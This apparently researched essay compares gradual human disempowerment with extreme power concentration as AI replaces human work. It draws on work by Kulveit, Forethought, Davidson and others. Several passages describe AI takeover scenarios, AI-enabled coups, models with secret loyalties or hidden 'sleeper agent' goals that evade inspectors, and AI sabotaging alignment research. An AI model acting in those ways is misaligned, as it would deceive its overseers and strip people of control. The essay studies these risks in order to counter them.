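# Gradual human disempowerment versus power concentration: who loses influence as AI replaces human work

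## How could people lose influence without anyone seizing power?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them, without any coordinated seizure of power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who argue that humanity as a whole could permanently lose power this way. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Related work examines extreme power concentration, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future without effective checks. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described that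 danger in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi.

Both accounts start from the premise that rulers have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and that firms have needed people to do the work. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". On his reading of history, democracy spread because a country with schooled citizens who had a say in government could outproduce and outfight its rivals. AI that did the producing and fighting at lower cost would remove that reason for democracy. Historians could dispute this account of democracy's spread, but the argument requires only that dependence on people was one of the things that kept rulers and employers from treating them worse.

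In this debate, influence means a share in the decisions that shape civilisation's direction. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls its loss disenfranchisement. He distinguishes it from incapacitation, in which people can no longer get food and shelter or build a decent life. Bales applies disenfranchisement to humanity as a species, so a world run on the whims of one human dictator would not qualify, because a human would still be deciding even if almost nobody else had any influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly rates human agency from 0 to 1 without specifying how influence is distributed among people.

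An AI is aligned with its operator to the extent that it pursues the goals the operator gives it, and an economy or a state is aligned with its population to the extent that it tends to produce what most people want. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about institutions. They think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to keep institutions aligned with the public. Duvenaud thinks people could lose control even if every AI followed its instructions exactly.

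An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues reach their conclusion in six steps:

1. People live among large systems, such as governments and markets, which they influence and which shape their future in turn. These systems are fairly well aligned with what people want, though nothing guarantees that they stay so.
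2. Two things maintain this alignment. People steer the systems explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, which ties them to human needs whether or not anyone is steering.
3. As AI takes over the labour and the thought, people become less able to influence the systems in either way, and the results may drift from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
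5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment with human wants in one can worsen it in the rest.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may become unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the idea that people have some control over institutions that depend on them. People notice explicit control, as when voters remove a government or customers stop buying a product. Implicit control needs no decision by anybody. An employer who lets the workforce starve has nothing to sell, and a government whose people flee loses its revenue and its soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that implicit control is hard to appreciate because it has never been absent. They concede that states have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide.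 But those states still depended on human beings, which left people some influence and meant that a system unable to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. That limit might disappear if AI did the work instead.

The two forms of control are also connected. Governments respect election results partly because, if they didn't, workers could strike, people could refuse to pay taxes and soldiers could refuse orders. As AI replaces human work, people could keep the vote but find that it has less and less effect on what governments do.

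The economist Tyler Cowen thought this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asked when humans were ever in control. That is a good challenge to anyone who thinks humanity steers its institutions on purpose, but it is a weaker objection here because the six claims require only that institutions have needed people. Cowen also saw no real argument that a critical mass of AI systems would collude against humans, and he expected AIs in China and America not to. He may well be right, but the mechanism involves no collusion, and rivalry between the two countries would, if anything, speed it up. His better objection is that if anyone can copy a capable model cheaply, AI might end up spread among many human owners who check one another. Whether those owners would keep real control of their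 AI is a separate dispute.

### The economy, and two ways of losing

In the economy, the pressure comes from ordinary decisions about hiring and investment. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the likely order of events. A financial firm adopts AI traders that beat human traders, and its competitors follow when they see it succeed. Some years later, a board overrules its AI's advice and the share price falls, because the AI had the better strategy. Nobody in this sequence sets out to disempower anyone, and the first people to adopt the technology gain power before they lose any. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist this pressure to lose their positions to people who don't.

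A standard reply from economics, based on comparative advantage, is that people should still find work at whatever they are least bad at, even if machines are better at everything. Duvenaud answers that involving a slow, unreliable human in a process that runs at machine speed may cost more than the human's work is worth. Investors would then stop paying for universities, because automation would bring a better return than education.

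People may also start to lose influence before AI replaces them at work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams could win because they are more efficient, even if their output reflects different values from those people would have expressed by themselves. If that happened, economically and culturally important work would move away from human values while humans still held the jobs, so employment figures would not show the change.

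People could lose influence in this way without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay as rich as before or grow richer but direct a shrinking share of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs. Suppose people receive all of the world's income today, and their income then grows tenfold while the economy grows a thousandfold. They would be ten times richer but would direct only 1 per cent of the spending.

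Duvenaud expects a phase like this to come first and perhaps last a long time, with cheap goods, better services and something like luxury apartments for all. The danger comes when a basic resource, such as land or energy, starts to limit growth. By then, an acre that keeps one family comfortable could run a great many digital minds instead, and the government or the rest of the economy might start to see the family as a waste. Relative disempowerment would then become absolute. Duvenaud calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and grants that people might keep collecting a small rent forever. Douglas is more doubtful. He writes in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025) that he does not expect property rights to hold by default, and he complains that many attempts to model the problem assume they will.

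The made-up example also treats people as a single group, which hides differences between them. If a few thousand shareholders own the machine economy and really control it, humans still direct nearly all the spending, but most people's share of it has collapsed. That outcome is extreme power concentration, not gradual disempowerment, and we can't distinguish the two using figures for average income or total output.

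### Culture and the state

People shape culture explicitly when they choose what to read, watch and repeat. They have also shaped it implicitly, because ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, and ways of life that ruined their followers tended to die out. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who criticises other parts of the argument, agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that cultural evolution has so far stayed within the range that keeps people economically productive, and therefore alive. Once AI systems write much of what other AI systems read, ideas can spread without benefiting the people who hold them.

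The early steps look harmless. In the 80,000 Hours account, media companies use AI to make more addictive entertainment, the entertainment changes what people want, and the same techniques later help sway elections. Whether such an industry is aligned with people depends on whether alignment means serving their interests or their preferences. Kulveit and colleagues use both terms, and the abstract of the conference version has "preferences" where the original had "interests". The difference is often small in the economy, but it matters in culture because a media industry that reshapes its audience's tastes can satisfy their preferences perfectly and still leave them worse off.

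Governments have depended on citizens for revenue, administration and defence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Duvenaud thinks governments would also restrict protest. States can tolerate it today because most people have jobs to go to and cannot block roads all day. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had unlimited free time, he thinks, a state that let protest remain as effective as it is now would collapse. Governments would also have less reason to let people move about freely, since people would no longer need to get to work. He worries that competition would force whichever party won to disempower the population.

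Oil states offer the closest test, since they can also raise money without taxing much labour. Norway is the obvious counterexample because it grew richer on oil and stayed democratic, and Douglas lists it among the cases he would most like someone to study. Norway shows that a windfall need not corrupt a democracy, but it is weak evidence about a state that can do without its people altogether. It was already a rich democracy when the oil money came, oil has never been close to the whole of its economy, and it still needed Norwegians to teach, build, nurse and serve in the army.

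### How one loss leads to the next

If only one of these systems drifted, people could use the others to correct it. They might pass laws to protect jobs, or come to look down on firms that employ nobody. Kulveit and colleagues think this defence would probably fail, because the drifting system can also change the others. Companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to spend some of the profit on lobbying and on swaying public opinion. Looser rules and a friendlier public let them replace more people, which brings in more money to spend. AI may also give governments unprecedented influence over what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against these changes.

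Competition drives much of this, but Douglas says that some readers missed part of the paper's argument by taking it to be about competition alone. He says that some patterns in society gain influence even without rivals, and that some technologies, which he compares to certain drugs, make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage. If he is right, a world government strong enough to regulate competition would solve only part of the problem.

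This account assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds the same assumption of uninterrupted progress in several gradual scenarios. The assumption matters because implicit control would survive in any field where AI stalled short of replacing people. Steady improvement is enough, even without a sudden leap.

### Who ends up with the power

Kulveit and colleagues note that debate has centred on power concentrating in a small group of humans, and they add the possibility that AI systems gain power at the expense of humans generally. Davidson doubts that this is a separate risk. He finds the story most convincing when it relies on AI that is misaligned with what humans want or when it ends with power concentrated among a few people.

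*Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes on the forum LessWrong, offers a way to lay the possibilities side by side. The notes grew out of an exchange with Nora Ammann, another of Kulveit's co-authors. They sort outcomes by who ends up with concentrated power, humans or AIs, and by whether someone sought that power or it emerged from forces that nobody directed. With an example in each cell, the grid looks like this:

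| | Humans end up with the power | AI systems end up with the power |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone seeks it** | Politicians carry out a ten-year plan to turn a democracy into a dictatorship | AI systems pursue goals of their own and take over |
| **Nobody plans it** | Automation moves income from wages to capital, and the owners of capital pull away from everyone else | Firms and governments hand decisions to AI, one at a time, to keep up with rivals |

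In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power by relying on AI systems where they would once have needed human supporters. Such a coup belongs at the top left, and gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it belongs at the bottom right. The notes describe both axes as spectrums and predict that most real cases will mix power-seeking with drift.

The notes give good reasons not to relabel the rows "sudden" and "gradual". The politicians with the ten-year plan act slowly but entirely deliberately. In the opposite case, AI systems with extraordinary powers of persuasion arrive before anyone has built defences against them, and rival companies release them because waiting would put them behind. Most people might lose the ability to judge their own interests within months, though nobody wanted that. One commenter objected that anything that survives must seek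 power in some sense, so the rows really measure how far ahead an actor plans. The author admitted that "emergent" was vague and suggested asking instead whether one should picture some actor consciously trying to concentrate power. Speed often correlates with the answer but doesn't determine it. The distinction matters a lot in practice, because investigators can look for a plot but have nobody to find when a slow process has no plotters.

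The grid also leaves out how many actors hold power at the end. Either an AI takeover or gradual disempowerment could end with a few AI systems in charge, or with what the notes call a power shift, where power stays spread among many actors, none of them human. Thousands of competing AI-run firms and agencies might then provide the checks and balances that Cowen expects, with no person taking part in them. The notes give no firm view on how likely a power shift is compared with concentration.

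## How could a small group gain what others lose?

Even a dictator needs other people's cooperation, and a coup fails if enough soldiers, officials and workers refuse to go along with it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how one person or a small group at the top could seize a state, even an established democracy, if AI made that cooperation unnecessary.

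They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each doing at least a month's thinking in a day. Those numbers assume that a copy needs no more computation than a human brain, which may be wrong. The argument would still hold with much smaller numbers, because a plotter needs only enough AI workers to replace the people who might have refused.

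### Replacing the people who could refuse

Human soldiers may disobey an order to fire on a crowd, and officials may leak a plan or resign over it, but developers could train AI replacements to obey one person unconditionally. Forethought worries most about this in the armed forces. A head of state could insist that military AI put presidential commands first, whatever the law required, and rivalry with another country could push the government to deploy the systems quickly, without proper safeguards. Obedient AI in the civil service would be dangerous even without armed robots, since it could help a leader watch, censor and target opponents. Strikes would lose much of their force because AI could do the strikers' work. After a coup, the leader could eventually replace even the people who had supported it, whereas past dictators have had to keep their supporters happy.

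AI systems can enable a coup even if nobody intends one when they are deployed. Presidents and chief executives want obedient staff for ordinary reasons, and Forethought expects them to press for loyal AI whether or not they ever think of seizing power. In one of its examples, developers train a military system to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first when they conflict. Such a flaw starts as carelessness under competitive pressure and leads to a seizure of power only when someone notices the opportunity.

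Legislators, judges and generals could object if a president openly demanded loyal AI, but not if the loyalty were secret. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the law and the public while working for a small group. An entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems, and systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest danger, especially once they have replaced the employees who might have noticed. Researchers have shown, by building "sleeper agents", that a model can hide a goal until it has a chance to act on it. It is much less certain that such a model could get past determined inspectors, and that would depend on how far the developer's technology was ahead of theirs.

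Plotters also need expert help, and any expert might reveal the plot. Exclusive access to the strongest AI would solve that problem, because a few executives or officials could get strategy, engineering and legal advice without telling another person. Only a few organisations develop frontier AI today. Rising costs or a government decision to centralise development could reduce their number, and a company whose AI did its research could pull well ahead of the rest. Its leaders might then reserve the best systems for themselves, citing security. Unlike the other two dangers, this one doesn't depend on the state having automated its army or ministries. The plotters also wouldn't need to control most of the armed forces. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

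Forethought considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely people to attempt a coup. A chief executive may have the best AI but commands no army and has no legal authority over anyone outside the company. A president has both but will usually depend on a company for the AI, so an alliance between the two is more worrying than either alone.

The argument applies whether or not developers have learned to align AI with its operator's goals. A leader can use aligned AI to take power, but if the AI only seems loyal, the coup may still work until the AI seizes power for itself. Forethought also thinks the risk would be serious with several equally capable AI companies, though considerably worse with a single dominant project.

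Seizing one country would not by itself amount to extreme power concentration, since no government today makes all the important decisions about the future. Forethought argues that rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over the others, so whoever seized the leading country could go on to control the rest. Controlling the rest requires much stronger assumptions than seizing one country. A coup in a country without frontier AI could be terrible for its people but barely change the global distribution of power.

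Forethought thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early enough. It wants developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, audit models for secret loyalties, adopt security measures that also apply to their own senior executives, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. It wants governments to write these requirements into contracts and law, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

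Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove the safeguards first, but argues that no one person could remove all of them, and that many leaders would never contemplate a coup unless they saw a clear chance of success. It adds that powerful people who don't know which of them would win have good reason to support rules that stop all of them. The safeguards are therefore easiest to agree on while the outcome is in doubt, because a leader who already expects to win has little reason to support them.

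### Concentration without a plot

Power could also become concentrated in a few hands without anyone planning a coup. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*, discusses economic forces and the erosion of public understanding as well as deliberate power grabs. The experts she consulted disagreed about which matters most.

Large undertakings have needed large numbers of people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. The people in charge had to pay these workers and persuade them that the work was at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, the money that would have gone to wages goes to whoever owns the AI, and nobody has to persuade the workers. Workers lose their income and their power to stop a project by refusing to work on it, and a small group at the top of the organisation gains that money and control.

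Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe how this might happen inside a firm in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then automate upwards, until almost only senior people are left. Hadshar's profile similarly describes organisations becoming top-heavy, with managers overseeing many AI agents, before the managers start to lose their jobs too. In the early stages, such a firm might look unusually egalitarian because everyone still working there is in charge of something.

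Workers' share of US income has drifted down since about 1970, which is the direction the argument predicts. But the fall began decades before AI could replace many workers, so AI can't explain most of it. Some measures of income also include the value equipment loses as it wears out, so a boom in short-lived computer hardware can lower the workers' share without making any owner richer. The trend also doesn't show how many people own the capital that receives the rest. And if work still brings in about half of all income, the economy still needs workers. Only a much larger fall, lasting years, would suggest that people were losing the bargaining power that both arguments are about.

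Drago and Laine took their title from the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their people. They argue that powerful actors of every kind, firms as well as governments, will stop investing in people once people no longer make them richer. 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to taxes, much as Kulveit and colleagues do, and adds that a government funded almost entirely by AI companies might start to serve those companies instead of its people. Voting could continue, but the economy might change so much from one election to the next that voters would always be judging a situation that no longer existed.

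The companies would then gain the influence that citizens had lost, but they might not keep it. A government that depends on one company for its revenue can still tax, regulate or nationalise that company, as many oil states did with the foreign firms that pumped their oil. Power could then pass from the executives to the state's leaders, which wouldn't help citizens but would change whom to watch.

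A country or company might also outgrow everyone else. If a country started with a quarter of world output and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent (both rates are invented), it would have more than half of world output after five years and about 99 per cent after 25, without conquering anyone. A company that started with half a per cent and grew at the same rate would need about 23 years to reach half. These results depend heavily on the gap in growth rates lasting. Rivals would keep trying to copy the technology, and a leader that needed foreign materials or customers would have to share some of the gains. 80,000 Hours acknowledges many such complications. It also raises the more speculative possibility that the leader in AI could be first to claim resources in space, and could hold them indefinitely if they proved easy to defend.

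If a country or company outgrew the rest of the world, it would hold concentrated power, but it might include a great many people. That power would end up with a handful of them only if the country or company was already very centralised, like an autocracy or a heavily automated company, or if somebody later seized control of it. A rich democracy that outgrew its rivals and stayed democratic would dominate other countries without meeting the definition of extreme power concentration.

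Most people would lose from this, but they would have to see it happening before they could stop it. Companies and governments may keep their strongest AI secret, sometimes for good security reasons, and events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People who rely on AI advisers may also get advice that favours the company that built the AI, because the company trained it that way or because nobody checked. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar described a future in which a handful of people control the political decisions that matter, partly by shaping everyone else's information and ideological commitments. She regards this as the least studied part of the problem, and she concedes in her profile that people's defences against persuasion may already be quite good. Confusion alone probably wouldn't concentrate power, but it would weaken resistance to anything else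 that did.

### How drift makes a seizure easier

The unplanned routes can create most of the conditions for a coup. Singular and secret loyalties are dangerous only once AI is doing important work in governments and armies. Ordinary competition could lead to that, as each ministry or regiment automates to save money or keep up with a rival. By the time somebody wanted to seize power, the people who could have refused to help might already have left for unrelated reasons. Great wealth would help the plotters buy political influence, and a confused public would be slow to object. In turn, a group that has captured a government or a leading company can use it to make more money and control more of what people hear.

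A fictional scenario in the profile combines these steps. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its main competitor 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could openly seize the council but don't need to, because the AI that drafts and evaluates the council's decisions already favours them.

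It is hard to say when a coup takes place in this story, or whether one does. The government centralises AI out of fear, and voters accept this because they want to beat China. But the council's AI is also quietly furthering Apex's interests, which an investigator could in principle discover. An investigation limited to military plots would miss that hidden influence, as would a study of employment and tax figures.

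### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an article for Forethought's newsletter, estimates how likely these routes are. It gives about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that developers can make AI reliably do what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold would put the overall risk from such cases at about 12 per cent.

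Routes involving heads of government account for more than half of the 23 per cent. In the two likeliest routes, either an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent. According to nonplus, these are less likely mainly because the company's own government could notice the growing threat and act against it in time.

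These figures are one person's careful judgement. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't provide evidence about unprecedented events. I would put more weight on the ranking of the routes than on the 23 per cent, because people can check the reason behind the ranking, which is that governments have police, courts and armies, and companies mostly don't. The remaining 77 per cent also includes bad outcomes, namely any future in which a few thousand people hold the power, and any in which humans have gradually handed it to AI systems that followed instructions throughout.

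A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers some evidence about whether governments check AI companies. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models threatened security. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court, and judges have disagreed about them. In 2026 a federal court in California made a preliminary finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech.

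The case supports the view that a government can and will act against a leading AI company, and therefore the lower figure for company leaders acting alone. It is weak evidence about a company with a decisive lead in AI, or one whose intentions the government hadn't noticed. The case also raises concern about heads of government, who account for more of the estimated risk. Forethought wants developers to use the terms of government contracts to limit what officials can do with AI, and here the government punished a company for asking for limits, at least in the Californian court's preliminary view. But the government's argument about a supplier's influence over its models resembles Forethought's own concern about secret loyalties. Checking companies can conflict with checking governments, and 80,000 Hours warns that more oversight of AI companies might make it easier for officials to take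 power.

### Why power might stay spread out

Much of the case for concentration depends on one developer getting far ahead. If AI that improves AI brings only modest gains, or the gains soon run out, competitors will catch up. Progress might also come to depend less on enormous training runs and more on the computing power used to run models, which could let more companies compete at the frontier. Customers could then choose among strong systems, and a would-be dictator would face opponents with AI about as good. This resembles Cowen's picture of many human owners checking one another, and I think it is the best reason to doubt the more extreme scenarios. Competition among developers would offer less protection against a head of state who controls the army's AI, because citizens with excellent AI assistants would still have no weapons.

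Most politicians, executives, judges and generals would lose power if fewer than 25 people took control, so they have reason to resist. In democracies, voters and the press would resist too. Hadshar told Qureshi that people can draw on centuries of thought about checks and balances, and she favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI. Existing institutions may therefore adapt without anyone designing a special defence against AI-enabled coups, though they may not adapt quickly enough. Groups that share an interest in preventing a seizure could also race to seize power themselves if each becomes convinced that another is about to try.

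Unreliable AI might also protect people, since someone plotting to seize power might not try if they feared the AI would turn on them. This would deter cautious plotters, but not in the case Forethought worries about, where the AI seems loyal but isn't. It would also be strange to rely on this protection, since developers are working hard to make AI more dependable.

80,000 Hours regards extreme concentration as far from guaranteed but likely enough to be very concerning.

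## Would the people at the top keep their influence?

Tom Davidson thinks the people at the top would probably keep their influence. He wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* as rough notes after spending a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. In it, he says the most convincing versions of their argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding the power. He can imagine all humans losing their influence even after developers have learned to make AI do what its operators want, but he guesses this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

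A tenth of a serious risk may still be serious. A tenth of nonplus's 23 per cent guess for control by fewer than 25 people would be about 2 per cent, though the two guesses rest on different assumptions. In the replies to the notes, one of Kulveit's co-authors objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as a coup. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary, but they still disagreed about whether the people who own the machines and run the governments could lose control of both.

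### How well aligned would the AI be?

Kulveit replied that his argument holds even if AI is aligned in the ordinary sense, meaning that it "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He conceded that the argument would fail if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after ideal reflection. Davidson still disagreed, even under Kulveit's weaker definition. If the AI resolved conflicts about as well as a fairly competent person, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

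Davidson also doubts that partial alignment would last. The most distinctive version of the story requires AI that, for years, neither seeks power nor serves people faithfully. During those years, companies could put millions of AIs to work on alignment research, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human. If those AIs were fairly well aligned with their operators, they would make progress, and their successors would make more. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson admits that AI might do neither if it cares only about getting good marks for its work, but he thinks people would probably notice.

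The co-author's best answer was that developers might know how to align an AI with its users and still not do it, because the aligned system would be slower or less capable than a rival's. This argument requires no unusual assumptions, and people can investigate it by measuring how much alignment reduces performance. It also partly supports Davidson's position, since misaligned AI would then be doing the damage.

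### Who directs the income?

Davidson points out that when income shifts from workers to the owners of machines, those owners are human by default and can have AI invest their money. Competition wouldn't force them to give up ownership, because they can let AI run a firm entirely and still collect the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, the low cost of copying them might push those wages down until they barely covered the cost of their computers, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson grants that few people own much capital, so he expects economic power to become much more concentrated.

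His argument assumes that owners direct what they own. In a hypothetical economy, income rises from 100, all of it under human direction, to 3,000, all of it from capital. If the owners direct all 3,000, people without capital lose and power concentrates. If AI-run firms instead direct 2,700 of it by criteria that the owners cannot change, humans direct the remaining 300, which is three times as much as before but only 10 per cent of the total. The share registers could be identical in both cases, so we couldn't tell from ownership figures which had happened.

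Kulveit thinks that ownership and control can separate like this. Britain's tax authority and its predecessors have collected money in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but the king no longer has much say in what is collected or how the government spends it. Kulveit added that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Davidson asked why that would matter more than it does today. A commenter answering for Kulveit said that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. That is a good answer for most people, but the largest shareholders would have far more influence than most people over the state that protects their property.

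The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their AI advice was. Davidson took this as a reason to expect wealth to concentrate among the humans who are allowed to invest. He seems right, because keeping the public out of a company leaves its shares with founders and funds rather than machines.

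History shows that owning the old economy may not be enough to keep influence. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the original paper, also cited the aristocracy's decline. But other people overtook the landowners. For everyone to lose influence, the newcomers would have to be AI-run firms that no human controlled.

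Duvenaud has described how that might look with an analogy about monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. Other humans care only about their own growth, and they get richer faster because they don't have monkeys to look after. Companies bid ever more for the forest and governments tax it more heavily, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. Duvenaud admits that the analogy is complicated. When another commenter compared humans to monkeys, Davidson replied that the human economy produces nothing for monkeys, whereas an economy that humans own would produce things for humans.

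A more practical worry, raised late in the exchange, is that an AI-run organisation might blur the line between spending that makes products and spending that serves its own ends. A data centre looks much the same in the accounts either way, and a tax on AI wages would not capture the second kind of spending. Davidson called this a distinctive and interesting way for the economy to shift towards what AI systems prefer. It is also the most believable way for firms to end up directing the 2,700 in the invented example, because the owners might not notice that they had lost anything.

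### Who decides what people want?

Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture too, because they will choose what to pay for even if AI produces most of what people read and watch. He expects some of them to fall for entertainment that exploits their weaknesses, as he thinks people already do on TikTok. But he thinks these people will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

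Kulveit objected that this argument assumes people's wants are fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example was political discussion on Twitter, where anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson answered that humans would own and control the AI that produced culture, and that ideas that harmed Musk would also reduce his influence.

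Human ownership may do little to preserve human influence. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that viewers often regret the time they spend on clickbait and its producers know what they are making, but a producer who switches to longer educational videos loses viewers. Giving each producer an aligned AI wouldn't change that. But a commenter on Davidson's notes recalled that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire partly because no royalist was as witty. Capable AI would make wit plentiful, so groups that wanted humans to stay in charge might need only 1 per cent of the spending on content to make theirs about as engaging as everyone else's.

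Kulveit is right that wealth doesn't protect anyone from persuasion. But a billionaire with foolish opinions controls as much money as one with sensible ones. Culture would disempower the people at the top only if it led them to give up control. The co-author thought the most worrying possibility was that people would come to believe they should hand as much power as possible to AI as fast as they can. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition could encourage this belief even while humans were still rich.

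### Do leaders run their institutions?

Davidson says a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and he can't see how they would lose power if their AI were aligned with them. They would want truthful advisers and could afford them, and those advisers would warn them in time.

Kulveit thinks this is a misunderstanding of how large institutions work. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it, and he expects an institution's AI to serve the institution too. The American government's AI, for example, might be aligned with the state, and officials would then approve decisions they had no real part in. If it were aligned with the president personally, that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight it.

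Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI faithful to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. An earlier comment by Duvenaud suggests an answer. In his scenario, a government deploys an AI slightly more capable than any human, and officials disagree about its instructions. Some want it to care about world peace and others about domestic interests, so it gets a confused mix of both. Factions keep trying to rewrite the instructions, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one particular power structure while everyone else has little influence. People do change the AI's goals, but none of them gets what they wanted. This would still be power concentration if a few humans ran the structure that won.

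Britain was Kulveit's example here as well, since its government does a great deal in the name of a king who decides very little. One commenter replied that kings lost their power by force. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power knowing what had happened to the others. On that reading, the equivalent would be AI systems taking some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to a conventional AI takeover. Another commenter added that medieval kings had always depended on powerful landowners, who put up with them partly because the crown settled their disputes.

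The monarchy shows that a title can long outlast the power that came with it. But it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without noticing or without a fight. The power kings lost also went to other humans.

### Could so few people fail to agree?

Davidson thinks leaders could agree to stop competing even if competition were pushing them all towards disaster. There are few of them, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who cheated would face retaliation. AI could help them negotiate. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in bunkers while their AI delegates competed, then come out and control whatever the delegates had won.

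The co-author found it quite easy to imagine them failing. A leader might accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does what it wants with everything they had. Leaders who took that deal would gain an advantage in the meantime, which would pressure more patient leaders to take it too. Even when everyone would gain from cooperating, there is usually no obviously correct way to divide the gains, and countries already go to war over disputes like that.

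A few executives couldn't settle the matter entirely among themselves, either, because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to and outsiders can challenge a deal in court. But Davidson imagines leaders who have learned from their own AI that they are about to lose everything, and they could press governments to change the law.

Duvenaud asks whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines neighbouring communities in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race. They might also compete to make threats they can't withdraw, or reject a complicated deal for fear that it would eventually leave their side powerless. He isn't sure which would happen. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed to the First World War. He thinks people could see it coming and made it worse by trying to prevent it.

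He also told 80,000 Hours that governments might keep fully obedient AI for themselves and give citizens a restricted version that wouldn't help them organise against the state. That would harm citizens but strengthen the people at the top. He thinks the most likely outcome is a period of gradual loss followed by something faster, such as a coup or a cartel that takes over the government. On that forecast, gradual disempowerment and power concentration are often stages of the same process.

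### Davidson's best case for the other side

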